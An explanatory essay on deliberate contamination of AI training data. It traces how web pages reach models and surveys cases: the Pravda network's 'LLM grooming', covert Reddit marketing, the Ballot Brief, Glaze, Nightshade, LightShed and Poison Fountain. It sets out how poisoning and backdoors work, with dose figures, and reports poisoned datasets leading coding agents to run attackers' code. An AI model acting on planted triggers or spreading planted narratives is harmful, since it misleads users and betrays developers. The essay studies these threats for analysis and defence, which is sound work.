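# Deliberate contamination of AI training data: intent, attribution and responsibility

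## What deliberate contamination is and how web text becomes training data

Deliberate contamination means publishing or altering content to change what AI systems learn or say. These are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Much of that text comes from the public web. Almost anyone can publish there, and no developer has the staff to read more than a small fraction of it, so people with something to gain from a model's answers have reason to write for models as well as for human readers.

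"Deliberate contamination" does not imply a particular motive, but the computer security term "data poisoning" does. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes poisoning attacks as manipulating training data to "implant malicious behaviors or degrade model reliability", and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An illustrator who alters her pictures so that image generators cannot copy her style meets the definition of deliberate contamination, but the security vocabulary fits her awkwardly because people disagree about whether she is attacking anyone.

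The contaminator is the person or group that creates or places the content. The developer collects the data and trains the model, and the deployer offers the model to users, for instance inside a search engine. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, but a bank that puts another company's model on its website is only a deployer. The European Union's AI Act calls both roles "provider". Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) separate them for convenience in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, and the distinction matters a good deal for remedies.

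Much bad training data involves no such aim. Sadeddine and colleagues separate data that is "naturally bad" from data that somebody has "purposefully poisoned". A blogger who gets the date of a battle wrong may cause a model to repeat the error without trying to influence it. Even a true sentence counts as deliberate contamination if its author planted it to change a model's answers.

Ordinary spam is harder to distinguish from deliberate contamination because the methods overlap. Bot networks and comment spam have long spread misleading stories to human readers, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show how the same methods can reach models instead. If a model learns from spam meant for people, the spammer did not intend it. Marketing can fall inside or outside the definition. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the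 AI Visibility Audit*, a post for marketers on the blog of the web archive Common Crawl, writes: "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." It seems fair to exclude a company that only stops blocking crawlers, since the content of its pages stays the same, but a company that writes pages to get chatbots to recommend its products meets the definition.

Machine-learning papers often use "contamination" in a different sense, to mean the leaking of test questions into training data. Developers compare models on public sets of questions, called benchmarks, and a model trained on those questions scores better than it should. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a separate cleaning step to remove such questions. Leaks can happen without anyone intending them, because people discuss and repost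 benchmark questions online and crawlers pick them up.

### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a garden tool maker called Tolvane sets up a small gardening site and publishes an article there claiming that its secateurs outlast every rival's, in the hope that chatbots will repeat the claim. Several parties, most of whom have never heard of Tolvane, then determine what happens to the article. Developers do not usually share full details of their training data, but Ettinger and colleagues released theirs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the AI company Reflection's procedure at length.

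Tolvane owns the site, so it controls the words, the links and a file called robots.txt, in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. A contaminator without a site can post on someone else's, for example in the comment section, but the owner of that site then decides whether the text stays up. According to Burns, the default settings of content delivery networks and firewalls now silently block AI crawlers, so crawlers may be unable to reach a page without its owner knowing.

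A crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links to find more. The best-known crawler used to gather training data belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose public archive feeds many training collections. Its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. This is only a sample of the web, because the crawler generally takes a random subset of each site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Crawls also add new pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports an archive of 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

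Tolvane's site still starts with low priority, because nobody links to it yet and Common Crawl guides its crawler partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. The crawler also fetches a page's raw code without running its scripts, so if a site assembles its text in the visitor's browser, the archive stores the page without that text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, found that this had happened to one influence network. Whoever runs the crawler controls what is collected at this stage. Site owners can ask not to be crawled through robots.txt, which Common Crawl honours but other crawlers can ignore. Developers may also use other suppliers. Reflection, for example, started from 245 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from third parties.

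The developer is in charge from here until deployment, starting with text extraction. A program strips out menus, buttons and footers and keeps what it identifies as the main text, so Tolvane's article is probably kept, but the slogan in its sidebar may not be. Ettinger and colleagues used an open-source extractor called Resiliparse, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on another recent model, favours one called Trafilatura. Reflection wrote its own because the open ones often damaged mathematics and code.

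Deduplication removes repeated text, which is common on the web because successive crawls collect the same pages and sites reprint one another. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three passes. They first discarded exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each document's text. They then looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster. Last, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, about eighty words, leaving at least one occurrence of each. If Tolvane had posted its article on a hundred sites, these passes would probably have removed most of the extra copies.

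Filters for language and quality remove much of the text that is discarded. Olmo 3's basic filters ran before deduplication, whereas Reflection removed exact copies first. The simpler rules drop addresses on a blocklist, documents that are very short or very long, pages stuffed with symbols or repeated phrases and, in Olmo 3's case, everything not in English. A classifier then gives each remaining page a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs using question-and-answer and chat collections as examples of good text and a sample of general web pages as examples of bad text. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, left out low-scoring pages and allowed the best to appear up to seven times in the final mix. Such a system could well score a fluent advertisement higher than an honest but clumsy article on pruning.

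Basic filters cut Olmo 3's web data from 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion. These figures don't give the odds that a single English page survives, because the first one counts a page again each time a crawl captured it, and an English-only rule would by itself remove more than half of a recent crawl. The chance that planted content ends up in the final training data is called its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.13% for text planted through comment sections.

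Most of these filters measure form. The one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also scores factual accuracy, which might count against Tolvane if the claim about the secateurs is false and checkable. But a quality score does not capture why somebody wrote a page, and Graf and colleagues observe that standard filters judge whole documents and were not designed specifically to catch planted text.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through the collected text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens and Beam through 23.8 trillion, of which Tolvane's article would contribute perhaps a thousand. Whatever the model learned from the article is spread across billions of weights, mixed with everything else it learned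 about secateurs, and is not stored as a file. Some developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, on more selective data. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens. More than half of it is synthetic, including much mathematics, code and reasoning, and a little over a quarter is web pages.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains it on exemplary answers to sample requests, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining data, and the developer chooses or commissions them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that ordinary web users can place text where developers will collect it for pretraining but cannot reach these later stages. An insider might be able to reach them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant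 Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that outside contractors often gather post-training data and that adversaries could infiltrate those contractors.

At deployment, the deployer takes over and decides where the model appears, whether it can search the web and which answers to screen out. By then, some time has passed since the training text was crawled. The Olmo 3 report came out in December 2025, but its crawl data stopped at the end of 2024. The gap was about six months for JoyAI-LLM Flash, whose April 2026 report describes crawls up to October 2025. Tolvane would probably wait at least that long for a model that had learned from its article.

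### Training and retrieval

Tolvane can influence chatbots more quickly through retrieval, a technique many of them use to search the web while answering. The system fetches pages that match the question and adds their text to it, and the model composes an answer from both. The article can affect answers as soon as the search system finds it. But retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the article won't affect the next conversation about secateurs unless the system fetches it again.

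OpenAI runs separate programs to collect training data and to find pages for ChatGPT's answers. GPTBot collects text that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when needed to answer a user's question. A site owner can allow GPTBot and refuse OAI-SearchBot, or the reverse. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both, so one visit could put Tolvane's article into this week's answers and into the training data of a later model.

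The difference between retrieved and learned content matters most when something has gone wrong. A deployer that learns of Tolvane's article can block the site, which stops retrieval from it at once. Deleting the article does not change a model that has already trained on it, however, and a deployer that licenses its model from another company often cannot retrain it and can at best screen its answers.

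DFRLab goes further and maintains that the only fix is a full, extremely expensive retraining, which seems too strong as a general rule. In small test models, Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training on clean data removed most of a planted brand preference, even at the highest dose they tried. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites experiments in which planted behaviour survived post-training. Further training may be enough in some cases and full retraining necessary in others, but a developer has to notice the problem before trying either. Researchers are also working on knowledge editing, which alters particular items in a trained model, though Sadeddine and colleagues mention it as a line of research, not a finished tool.

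Anyone who sees a chatbot praise Tolvane secateurs therefore has to find out whether the system had just retrieved the article. A link to Tolvane's site in the answer suggests that it had, but if search was switched off, the evidence points to training.

### What planted text can do to a model

Security researchers worry most about backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor. A backdoor might make a model produce gibberish whenever a user mentions a certain company. In experiments, as few as 250 documents have been enough to install one. If the model is an agent that can run commands or send messages, the trigger might also set off such an action.

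Tolvane wants a milder effect, a shifted belief or preference that needs no trigger. The model becomes somewhat more likely to name one brand, or to present one account of a war as true, whenever the subject comes up. Graf and colleagues test for this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a sentence favouring, say, Citroën over Renault and to the same sentence with the names swapped. Such a shift is nearly impossible to spot in a single answer, because a model trained only on text by sincere enthusiasts could have produced the same words.

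A contaminator may also have no message to spread and only want to make the model worse. The damage can be more errors, more nonsense or, in a subtler form that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes, confidence that no longer matches accuracy.

### Who contaminates, and for whom

People who deliberately contaminate training data differ in what they want from the model and whom they hope to reach through it. A single web page can serve more than one aim.

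| Aim | Intended effect | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| State propaganda | The model repeats a government's account of events, or presents it as one respectable view among others | Chatbot users, often in other countries |
| Marketing | The model recommends a product or company | People asking what to buy |
| Sabotage | The model works worse, or fails on chosen subjects | The developer, and users who lose a useful tool |
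| Protection of one's own work | The model learns nothing usable from the work, or cannot imitate it | Developers and their crawlers; human visitors should notice nothing |
| Protest | Taking material without consent becomes costly or unreliable | Developers, and a public that hears about the protest |
| Satire | The model repeats a joke as fact | Human readers who get the joke |
| Demonstration by journalists or researchers | The model repeats a harmless invention, which proves that it can happen | Developers, regulators and the press |
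| Well-meant shaping of future models | Later models pick up better values or a fairer picture of some subject | The future models, and through them their users |

The kinds of contamination in these rows differ more in their need for secrecy than in their methods. Propaganda and covert marketing work best if nobody finds out, but a demonstration serves no purpose until its author reveals it, and a protest usually needs publicity too.

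One view is that contamination is an attack and its author is responsible. This view depends on whether planted text reaches training data, how much of it is needed to change a model, and whether investigators can trace a model's behaviour to a document and the document to a person. Another is that at least some contamination is legitimate self-defence or protest. This requires that someone can tell protest and satire from manipulation, and that the harm falls more on developers than on bystanders. The third view is that those who collect the data and deploy the model are responsible. Its strength depends on whether they can detect planted text or verify where their data came from, and on what the law already requires of them.

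## The view that contamination is an attack and its author is responsible

Security researchers, investigators of influence operations and companies whose products outsiders have manipulated usually describe contamination as an attack. Microsoft, for example, uses the term "memory poisoning" when an outsider plants "unauthorized instructions" or supposed facts in the notes that an AI assistant keeps about its user. The word "unauthorized" implies that the outsider does wrong by acting without permission, as well as by planting anything false.

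The first argument for this view is that contamination is intentional. Somebody who writes a page so that chatbots will repeat it has chosen that result, and people are ordinarily responsible for the results they choose. Contaminators also tend to hide what they are doing, which suggests that they expect others to object and keeps those people from protecting themselves. Tolvane, the imaginary maker of secateurs, may write what it likes in its own catalogue, but ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, and Tolvane has no more right to decide ChatGPT's answers than to edit a rival's catalogue. Finally, the harm falls on the chatbot's users, who asked a question in good faith and did not agree to the contamination.

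This view rests mainly on harm to users, and its holders need to explain why that harm is worse than the harm of ordinary propaganda or advertising, which nobody agrees to either. They answer that a chatbot can remove the signs people use to judge a claim. Someone who reads praise for secateurs on Tolvane's own site can see who is talking and discount it, but may see no sign of Tolvane when a chatbot gives them the same sentence. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) accepts that an answer may cite even a hostile state's website without harm, provided that it names the source clearly and puts the claim in context. The risk grows when the answer leaves out the context. A model that learned the claim in training usually has no source to name.

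The whole argument applies most clearly to people who tamper with a dataset or model that others will download and build on. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents, which write and run software, to execute an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to an instruction to do whatever the attacker chose. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to slip such an instruction into a dataset that strangers will use. A researcher might do so as a test, but would presumably tell the users afterwards.

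Intent is harder to read when a contaminator has only put ordinary text on the public web.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material for readers in many countries. VIGINUM (2024), the French government service that monitors foreign information operations, first exposed the network as part of a larger operation that it named Portal Kombat. The European Union has since sanctioned Tigerweb, the Crimea-based company that VIGINUM identified as the operator. Software copies all of the network's articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them and posts them on sites for particular countries, languages and even politicians. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the five largest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and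 RT. The network also gives several of these outlets a way around EU sanctions.

The most detailed attempt to measure the network is the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Its disinformation researchers found 97 sites and counted the articles that ten of them, chosen at random, published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. Applied to the whole network, the average gave about 20,000 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The sample was small for counts that vary so much, and one site supplied more than half of its articles. But the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the United States site, which was not sampled, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. By March 2026,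 DFRLab put the network at more than 150 sites and more than eighty languages.

In February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told Belgium's prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was catastrophic and that manpower was running low. The story appeared in eleven languages and relied on a short article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab concludes that the call probably never took place, because no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported it and neither government issued a statement about it.

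Hardly anybody reads these sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The network's sites linked to 67 Telegram channels, which had a median of eight subscribers, and the dozen X accounts that still worked all followed one another. The sites are also unpleasant to use. They have no search function, pictures and videos overlap, scrolling often fails, and the automatic translation makes errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies.

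The American Sunlight Project infers from this that the network is meant mainly for machines. It reasons that operators who wanted human readers would have repaired the sites and advertised them, and that Russian propagandists have spent heavily on human audiences elsewhere. The group calls the technique "LLM grooming", which means placing large amounts of content where language models will take it in, so that they become more likely to reproduce a particular narrative or worldview. It acknowledges that web designers have long tailored sites to search engines and now do the same for chatbots, but it distinguishes grooming from this work by its "malign intent". DFRLab is more confident and writes that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of language models. It adds that the English-language site has a sitemap, a machine-readable list of pages that makes the whole site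 easy for crawlers to collect, and many of those pages have reached Common Crawl.

All of this evidence is circumstantial, and some of it is weak. The American Sunlight Project points out that the network started in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. But the EU had started to ban Russian state media in March 2022, so the date also fits an attempt to get around the bans. Search engines also use sitemaps. And a contractor paid by the article might produce an enormous, ugly and unread network without caring who or what it reached.

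The American Sunlight Project also offers two other explanations, which it thinks could be true alongside grooming. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that other sites pick up their material, as some Wikipedia pages already have. They may also be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have seen repeatedly, especially if these seem to come from several sources. Both explanations require people to see the claims somewhere, and because the network has so few visitors, that would have to happen mostly through intermediaries such as search engines, encyclopedias and chatbots. It therefore seems well established that the network is meant at least partly for machines. Its operators likely have language models particularly in mind, but "almost certainly" is a bit strong.

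This uncertainty matters less for responsibility than it might seem. If the operators hoped a search engine would spread the story of the telephone call and a chatbot did so instead, they still meant people to believe it. Concealment is also easy to establish here. An RT article published under another name and address can get past a reader who distrusts RT and a developer who has blocked only RT's own site.

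### Peptide sellers on Reddit

Commercial contaminators have a more ordinary motive. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), a June article for the technology news site 404 Media, reported on r/biohackers, a long-running Reddit forum about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. The forum's moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies market some of them for unapproved uses or as grey-market compounds. The moderators called the practice AEO, or "answer engine optimisation", the marketing trade's term for getting a product or claim into AI systems' answers.

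The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that marketing agencies also took part and used AI agents to produce the posts. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from press coverage, so it adds little independent evidence. Most of what is known about the campaign comes from the moderators, who can see suspicious posting patterns but cannot easily prove who paid for the posts.

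If their account is right, the posts relied on deception in a way that an advertisement does not. People value a forum like r/biohackers because its members seem to have nothing to sell. A member's report that a peptide healed his shoulder is some evidence, but the same report from the seller is much weaker evidence. The companies wanted chatbots to treat sellers' claims as if they came from ordinary members. A user who asks a chatbot about a drug then gets a sales pitch that looks like patients' experience, and bad advice about drugs could injure someone.

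The campaign also harmed the forum. Moderators responded by banning all new posts about peptides and hormone therapy, so members with honest questions about them could no longer post them there. The OECD entry describes this kind of damage to the community as harm that has already happened, and the danger to people who rely on AI for health information as a risk.

As far as anyone has reported, the campaign worked through retrieval. The moderators complained that "AI search engines increasingly pull answers from Reddit", which refers to what chatbots read while answering. The posts might also end up in the training data of later models, but the sellers did not need that. They also seem not to have needed much text. Twelve days after the first article, Koebler reported on research in which thirteen words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were enough to make AI agents pass on spam fairly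 consistently. Strictly speaking, the sellers may have changed nothing in a system they did not own, since the model's weights stayed as they were. Holders of the attack view can give up the claim that the sellers altered someone else's system without losing much, because users received the same misleading answers either way.

### The Ballot Brief

The Ballot Brief is a harder case for them because its founder has been fairly open about his aim. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video site Rumble, was frustrated by how long it took to find information about political candidates in the United States. He used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from the web and published them on a website. Duncan and Schaul (2026) reported in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, published in the Washington Post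 in October, shortly before the midterm elections, that he wanted chatbots as well as voters to use the site.

The Post tested chatbots from six companies by asking each for a voter guide for one address in every American county, about 3,100 in all. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. According to Ezrick's own figures, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in thirty days. Here too the chatbots fetched pages as they answered, and nobody has suggested that the site altered a model.

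The reporters also found many mistakes on the site. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this. It merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one, gave several members of the House the wrong committee posts, and wrongly stated that some members of Congress seemed to have no campaign website. Ezrick said that he strives for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after seeing the findings. In the companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) found that chatbots often got things wrong because they cited sites with incorrect information that AI seemed to have helped produce. Voters can therefore suffer the kind of harm that proponents of the attack view fear, even when nobody has tried to deceive them.

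If Ezrick had corrected every error before chatbots began using the site, though, it is hard to see what would have been wrong with it. He told reporters what he was trying to do. An apparent early version of the site's "About" page describes the Ballot Brief as a nonpartisan project for voters with visible sourcing and does not mention chatbots, but few publishers say on their sites that they want chatbots to use them. If it were wrong to publish accurate information in the hope that chatbots would use it, it would also be wrong for a county election office to format its polling hours so that chatbots could read them.

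Smarter.Vote, another site in the Post's tests, also relies on AI to describe candidates. Its founder, Jacob Loukota, told Duncan and Schaul that AI bots had cited it 1.7 million times, although he had not planned for that. Ezrick aimed at chatbots and Loukota did not, but a voter who relies on either site runs much the same risk of error, so any fault in the two sites has to do with their accuracy.

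Apart from the errors, Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, objects that one man has gained outsize influence over what voters hear. He also worries that this man was recently the marketing chief of Rumble, which he calls far-right. He offers this as a reason for caution and does not show that the profiles lean to one side, and the errors that the Post lists look like an automated system's mistakes. Still, a site can be slanted in what it selects even if every sentence is accurate, and a slant that would hardly matter on an obscure website matters more when Copilot cites the site in three answers out of four.

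Ezrick's efforts only partly explain that influence. Faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, an established election site with a staff of about ninety, had been blocking ChatGPT, which removed an obvious alternative source. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI could evidently reduce its reliance on the site within days of being alerted. The Ballot Brief fits the definition of deliberate contamination because Ezrick published it partly to change what chatbots say, but calling it an attack seems wrong. He is responsible for its mistakes as any careless publisher would be.

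### Publishing on one's own page

The main objection to the attack view is that someone who puts text on their own site intrudes on nobody. Ezrick and Tolvane both published on their own sites, as the operators of the Pravda network do. Tolvane never touched OpenAI's computers. A developer sent a crawler to Tolvane's site, copied the article and trained a model on it without asking whether any of it was true. If an encyclopedia's editors copied pages from a stranger's diary and some of their entries turned out to be false, they could hardly accuse the stranger of attacking the encyclopedia.

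This argument does not help the peptide sellers, who posted on someone else's forum, where the moderators objected, or anyone who tampers with a shared dataset. But it covers much of what contaminators do, and it exposes a weakness in the claim that they interfere with someone else's property. A developer that crawls the open web has not given permission for any particular page to influence its model. If that lack of permission made a page an attack, a sincere and accurate article on pruning would also be an attack.

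Holders of the attack view can reply that contamination is wrong whether or not it involves intrusion. Suppose a man puts up an official-looking road sign in his own front garden, directing drivers towards a bridge he knows is closed. He has stayed on his own land and the drivers chose to follow the sign, but he is still to blame for their trouble because he expected them to trust it. Contaminators who publish falsehoods for crawlers rely on trust in the same way, except that the machine treats the page as reliable and a person who never saw it bears the result. The American Sunlight Project similarly distinguishes grooming from ordinary web optimisation by the publisher's intent. Whether computer misuse laws cover such conduct is a separate question, since many lies are wrong without involving unauthorised access.

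The reply works, but it narrows the view. If the wrong is deceiving people or knowingly exposing them to harm, the view no longer covers everyone who writes for machines. It covers the story of Zelenskyy's telephone call if the operators knew it was false or did not care, and it covers Tolvane if the company knows its secateurs are no better than anyone else's. It does not cover an accurate and open version of the Ballot Brief. The accuser must also show what the author knew and intended, which an accusation of trespass would mostly not have required.

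The reply also doesn't make the author the only one responsible. If a navigation company copied the sign in the garden into its maps without checking, the drivers could fairly complain about the company as well. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study of AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) attributed differences in how often answers cited hostile-state sources mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, which their developers and deployers control. People who hold the attack view can accept this, since two parties can share the blame for one harm, but they would deny that a company's failure to check excuses the man who put up the sign.

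## The view that contamination is legitimate self-defence or protest

Many people who contaminate training data have a grievance against the companies that train AI models, and they think it justifies the contamination. An illustrator may alter her pictures because developers copy them without asking. Someone else may publish faulty text because he believes that nobody should build such systems at all.

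People often treat self-defence and protest as the same argument because both kinds of contaminator leave altered material where crawlers will collect it, and both may call it poison. But the illustrator claims a right over her own work, and a developer could satisfy her by not using it. The opponent of AI need not have lost anything himself, and would be satisfied only if developers stopped building AI.

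### How Glaze and Nightshade alter a picture

A team at the University of Chicago built the two best-known tools for artists. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the first as a response to style mimicry. A mimic downloads as few as twenty of an artist's pictures and fine-tunes an open image model, training it a little further on them so that it can produce new pictures in the artist's style. This takes less than twenty minutes on a cheap home graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and released the model for anyone to use.

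Glaze exploits a difference between how people see pictures and how image models process them. A model converts a picture into numbers, called features, that summarise its content and style. Small changes to many pixels can alter these numbers a lot, even if a person barely notices the changes. Glaze picks a style unlike the artist's own and computes the smallest changes that will shift the picture's features towards it. If an artist paints pale watercolours, the target might be dark, heavy oils. Visitors to her site still see a watercolour, but a model fine-tuned on her pictures learns to connect her name with something closer to the oils.

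The team asked more than a thousand artists to judge the results. About 92% found the changes small enough not to spoil the art, and 93% rated the protection successful. The share rating it successful fell to 87% when an artist could treat only a quarter of her online work, because the rest was already in circulation. Artists worried about AI may have judged generously, but an automated measure of style gave similar results.

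Glaze does little to a large model trained on millions of other people's pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade to damage the model itself. Nightshade changes a photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, while keeping the visible difference below a fixed limit. The picture is still captioned "dog", and people still see a dog. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when users ask for dogs. The University of Cambridge (2025) describes Glaze as passive and Nightshade as actively corrupting the learning process.

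Nightshade needed surprisingly few pictures to work. An image model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction concern any one subject. Dogs, for example, accounted for about 0.1% of the pictures in a popular training collection. Ordinary pictures of dogs also vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push it in the same direction.

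In the original tests, the team updated three leading open models of the time with 100,000 new pictures each and trained a smaller model from scratch. About a hundred altered pictures were enough to make a model produce the wrong image most of the time, and fifty had a strong effect. The damage spread to related subjects, so a model poisoned on "dog" also failed on "puppy" and "husky". When the team targeted 250 subjects at once in Stable Diffusion XL, with a hundred pictures for each, the model did worse on standard measures than an image generator from 2017.

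These results have to be scaled up to apply to a model trained on the whole web. The hundred pictures made up one in a thousand of the new training data. In the tests that trained models from scratch, the number of altered pictures required rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, at about 2% of those related to the subject. The three established models had seen nearly a million related pictures per subject on average. At the same rate, someone would need around 20,000 altered pictures to spoil one subject in a new model of that size. A single illustrator will not draw that many, but a film studio or a large group of artists might. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so there was certainly interest.

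### Removing the protection

An artist has to alter a picture before posting it, and anyone who copies it can then wait for a better way to undo the change. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (Porres and Gomez-Villa, 2024) reported that some artists saw poisoning as the only way to protect their work, but warned that Glaze and Nightshade "are not permanent solutions".

The next year, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that detects whether someone has treated a picture with a known tool, estimates the pattern the tool added, using publicly available treated pictures as a guide, and then removes it. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, LightShed detected Nightshade's pictures with 99.98% accuracy. The filters that Nightshade's inventors tried in 2023 did far worse. One, which checks whether a picture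 matches its caption, caught only 47% of the altered pictures and flagged a tenth of the clean ones. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from treated pictures without restoring them first. They studied textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one new object or style from a handful of pictures. Image models learn by predicting the random noise that has been added to a picture, and the team found that poison does most of its damage when there is little noise. They therefore compressed the pictures, trained only at high noise levels and concentrated the training on the part of each picture that showed the object. Across six kinds of poison,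 the results matched those from clean pictures.

By 2026 a mimic no longer needed a specialised method. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text prompt, removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, and did so better than attacks designed for the purpose.

This work shows that an artist cannot rely on the protection against someone who wants to remove it. She could end up worse off if she trusts it and posts pictures she would otherwise have kept private. None of the work shows that developers routinely clean the pictures they collect.

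Nightshade's inventors argued that even if developers learned to spot treated pictures, the treatment would still act as a "do-not-train" filter. A developer who detects the pictures and discards them has done what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because it lets a developer remove the protection and keep the pictures. But a developer who does this can hardly claim to be unaware that the artist objected.

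### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in early January 2026, is a protest against AI itself. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows the links collects a practically endless stream of generated material, much of it computer code with deliberate mistakes. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website, where the organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species and add, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

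Little is known about who runs it. An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies, but this person has an obvious interest in making the project sound important. The insider also said that nobody can now stop the technology, because it has spread around the world, and that "What's left is weapons." *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions only a single developer, who announces and discusses the service on the Reddit forum r/PoisonFountain. The project may therefore be the work of several engineers or of one person.

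Zhang and colleagues also provide the best evidence of how widely it has spread. They searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities concerned with AI, written between November 2022 and June 2026, for mentions of tools and actions directed against AI. Poison Fountain came up 64 times, compared with 465 for Nightshade and 446 for Glaze. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Poison Fountain had existed for only about five months of that period, but the sample also included its own forum. Only 4.6% of the actions the researchers found involved this kind of poisoning.

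The material varies in quality as poison. The researchers found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples, but none of these faults in the other third. Some of the service's output has reached Common Crawl, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has shown that it made any model worse.

### Is altering one's own work self-defence?

Philosophers usually hold that harming someone in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that no gentler means would work, and proportionate to the threat. The harm should also fall on someone responsible for that threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "Self-Defense" (1991), argues that a person may kill an attacker to save her own life but may not kill a bystander to do so. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), distinguishes harming people who have made themselves liable to it from harming people who have not, which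 is much harder to justify. Both write about killing, but the conditions also apply to smaller harms.

The use of Glaze hardly needs this defence, because nobody is entitled to a usable copy of an illustrator's style, and the only person who gets bad pictures is the one who tried to imitate her. That would be true even if training on public pictures wronged nobody. Supporters of AI also seem to accept the use of Glaze. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in pro-AI forums criticising cloaking, poisoning and similar tools. Six doubted that the tools work, but none opposed their use in principle.

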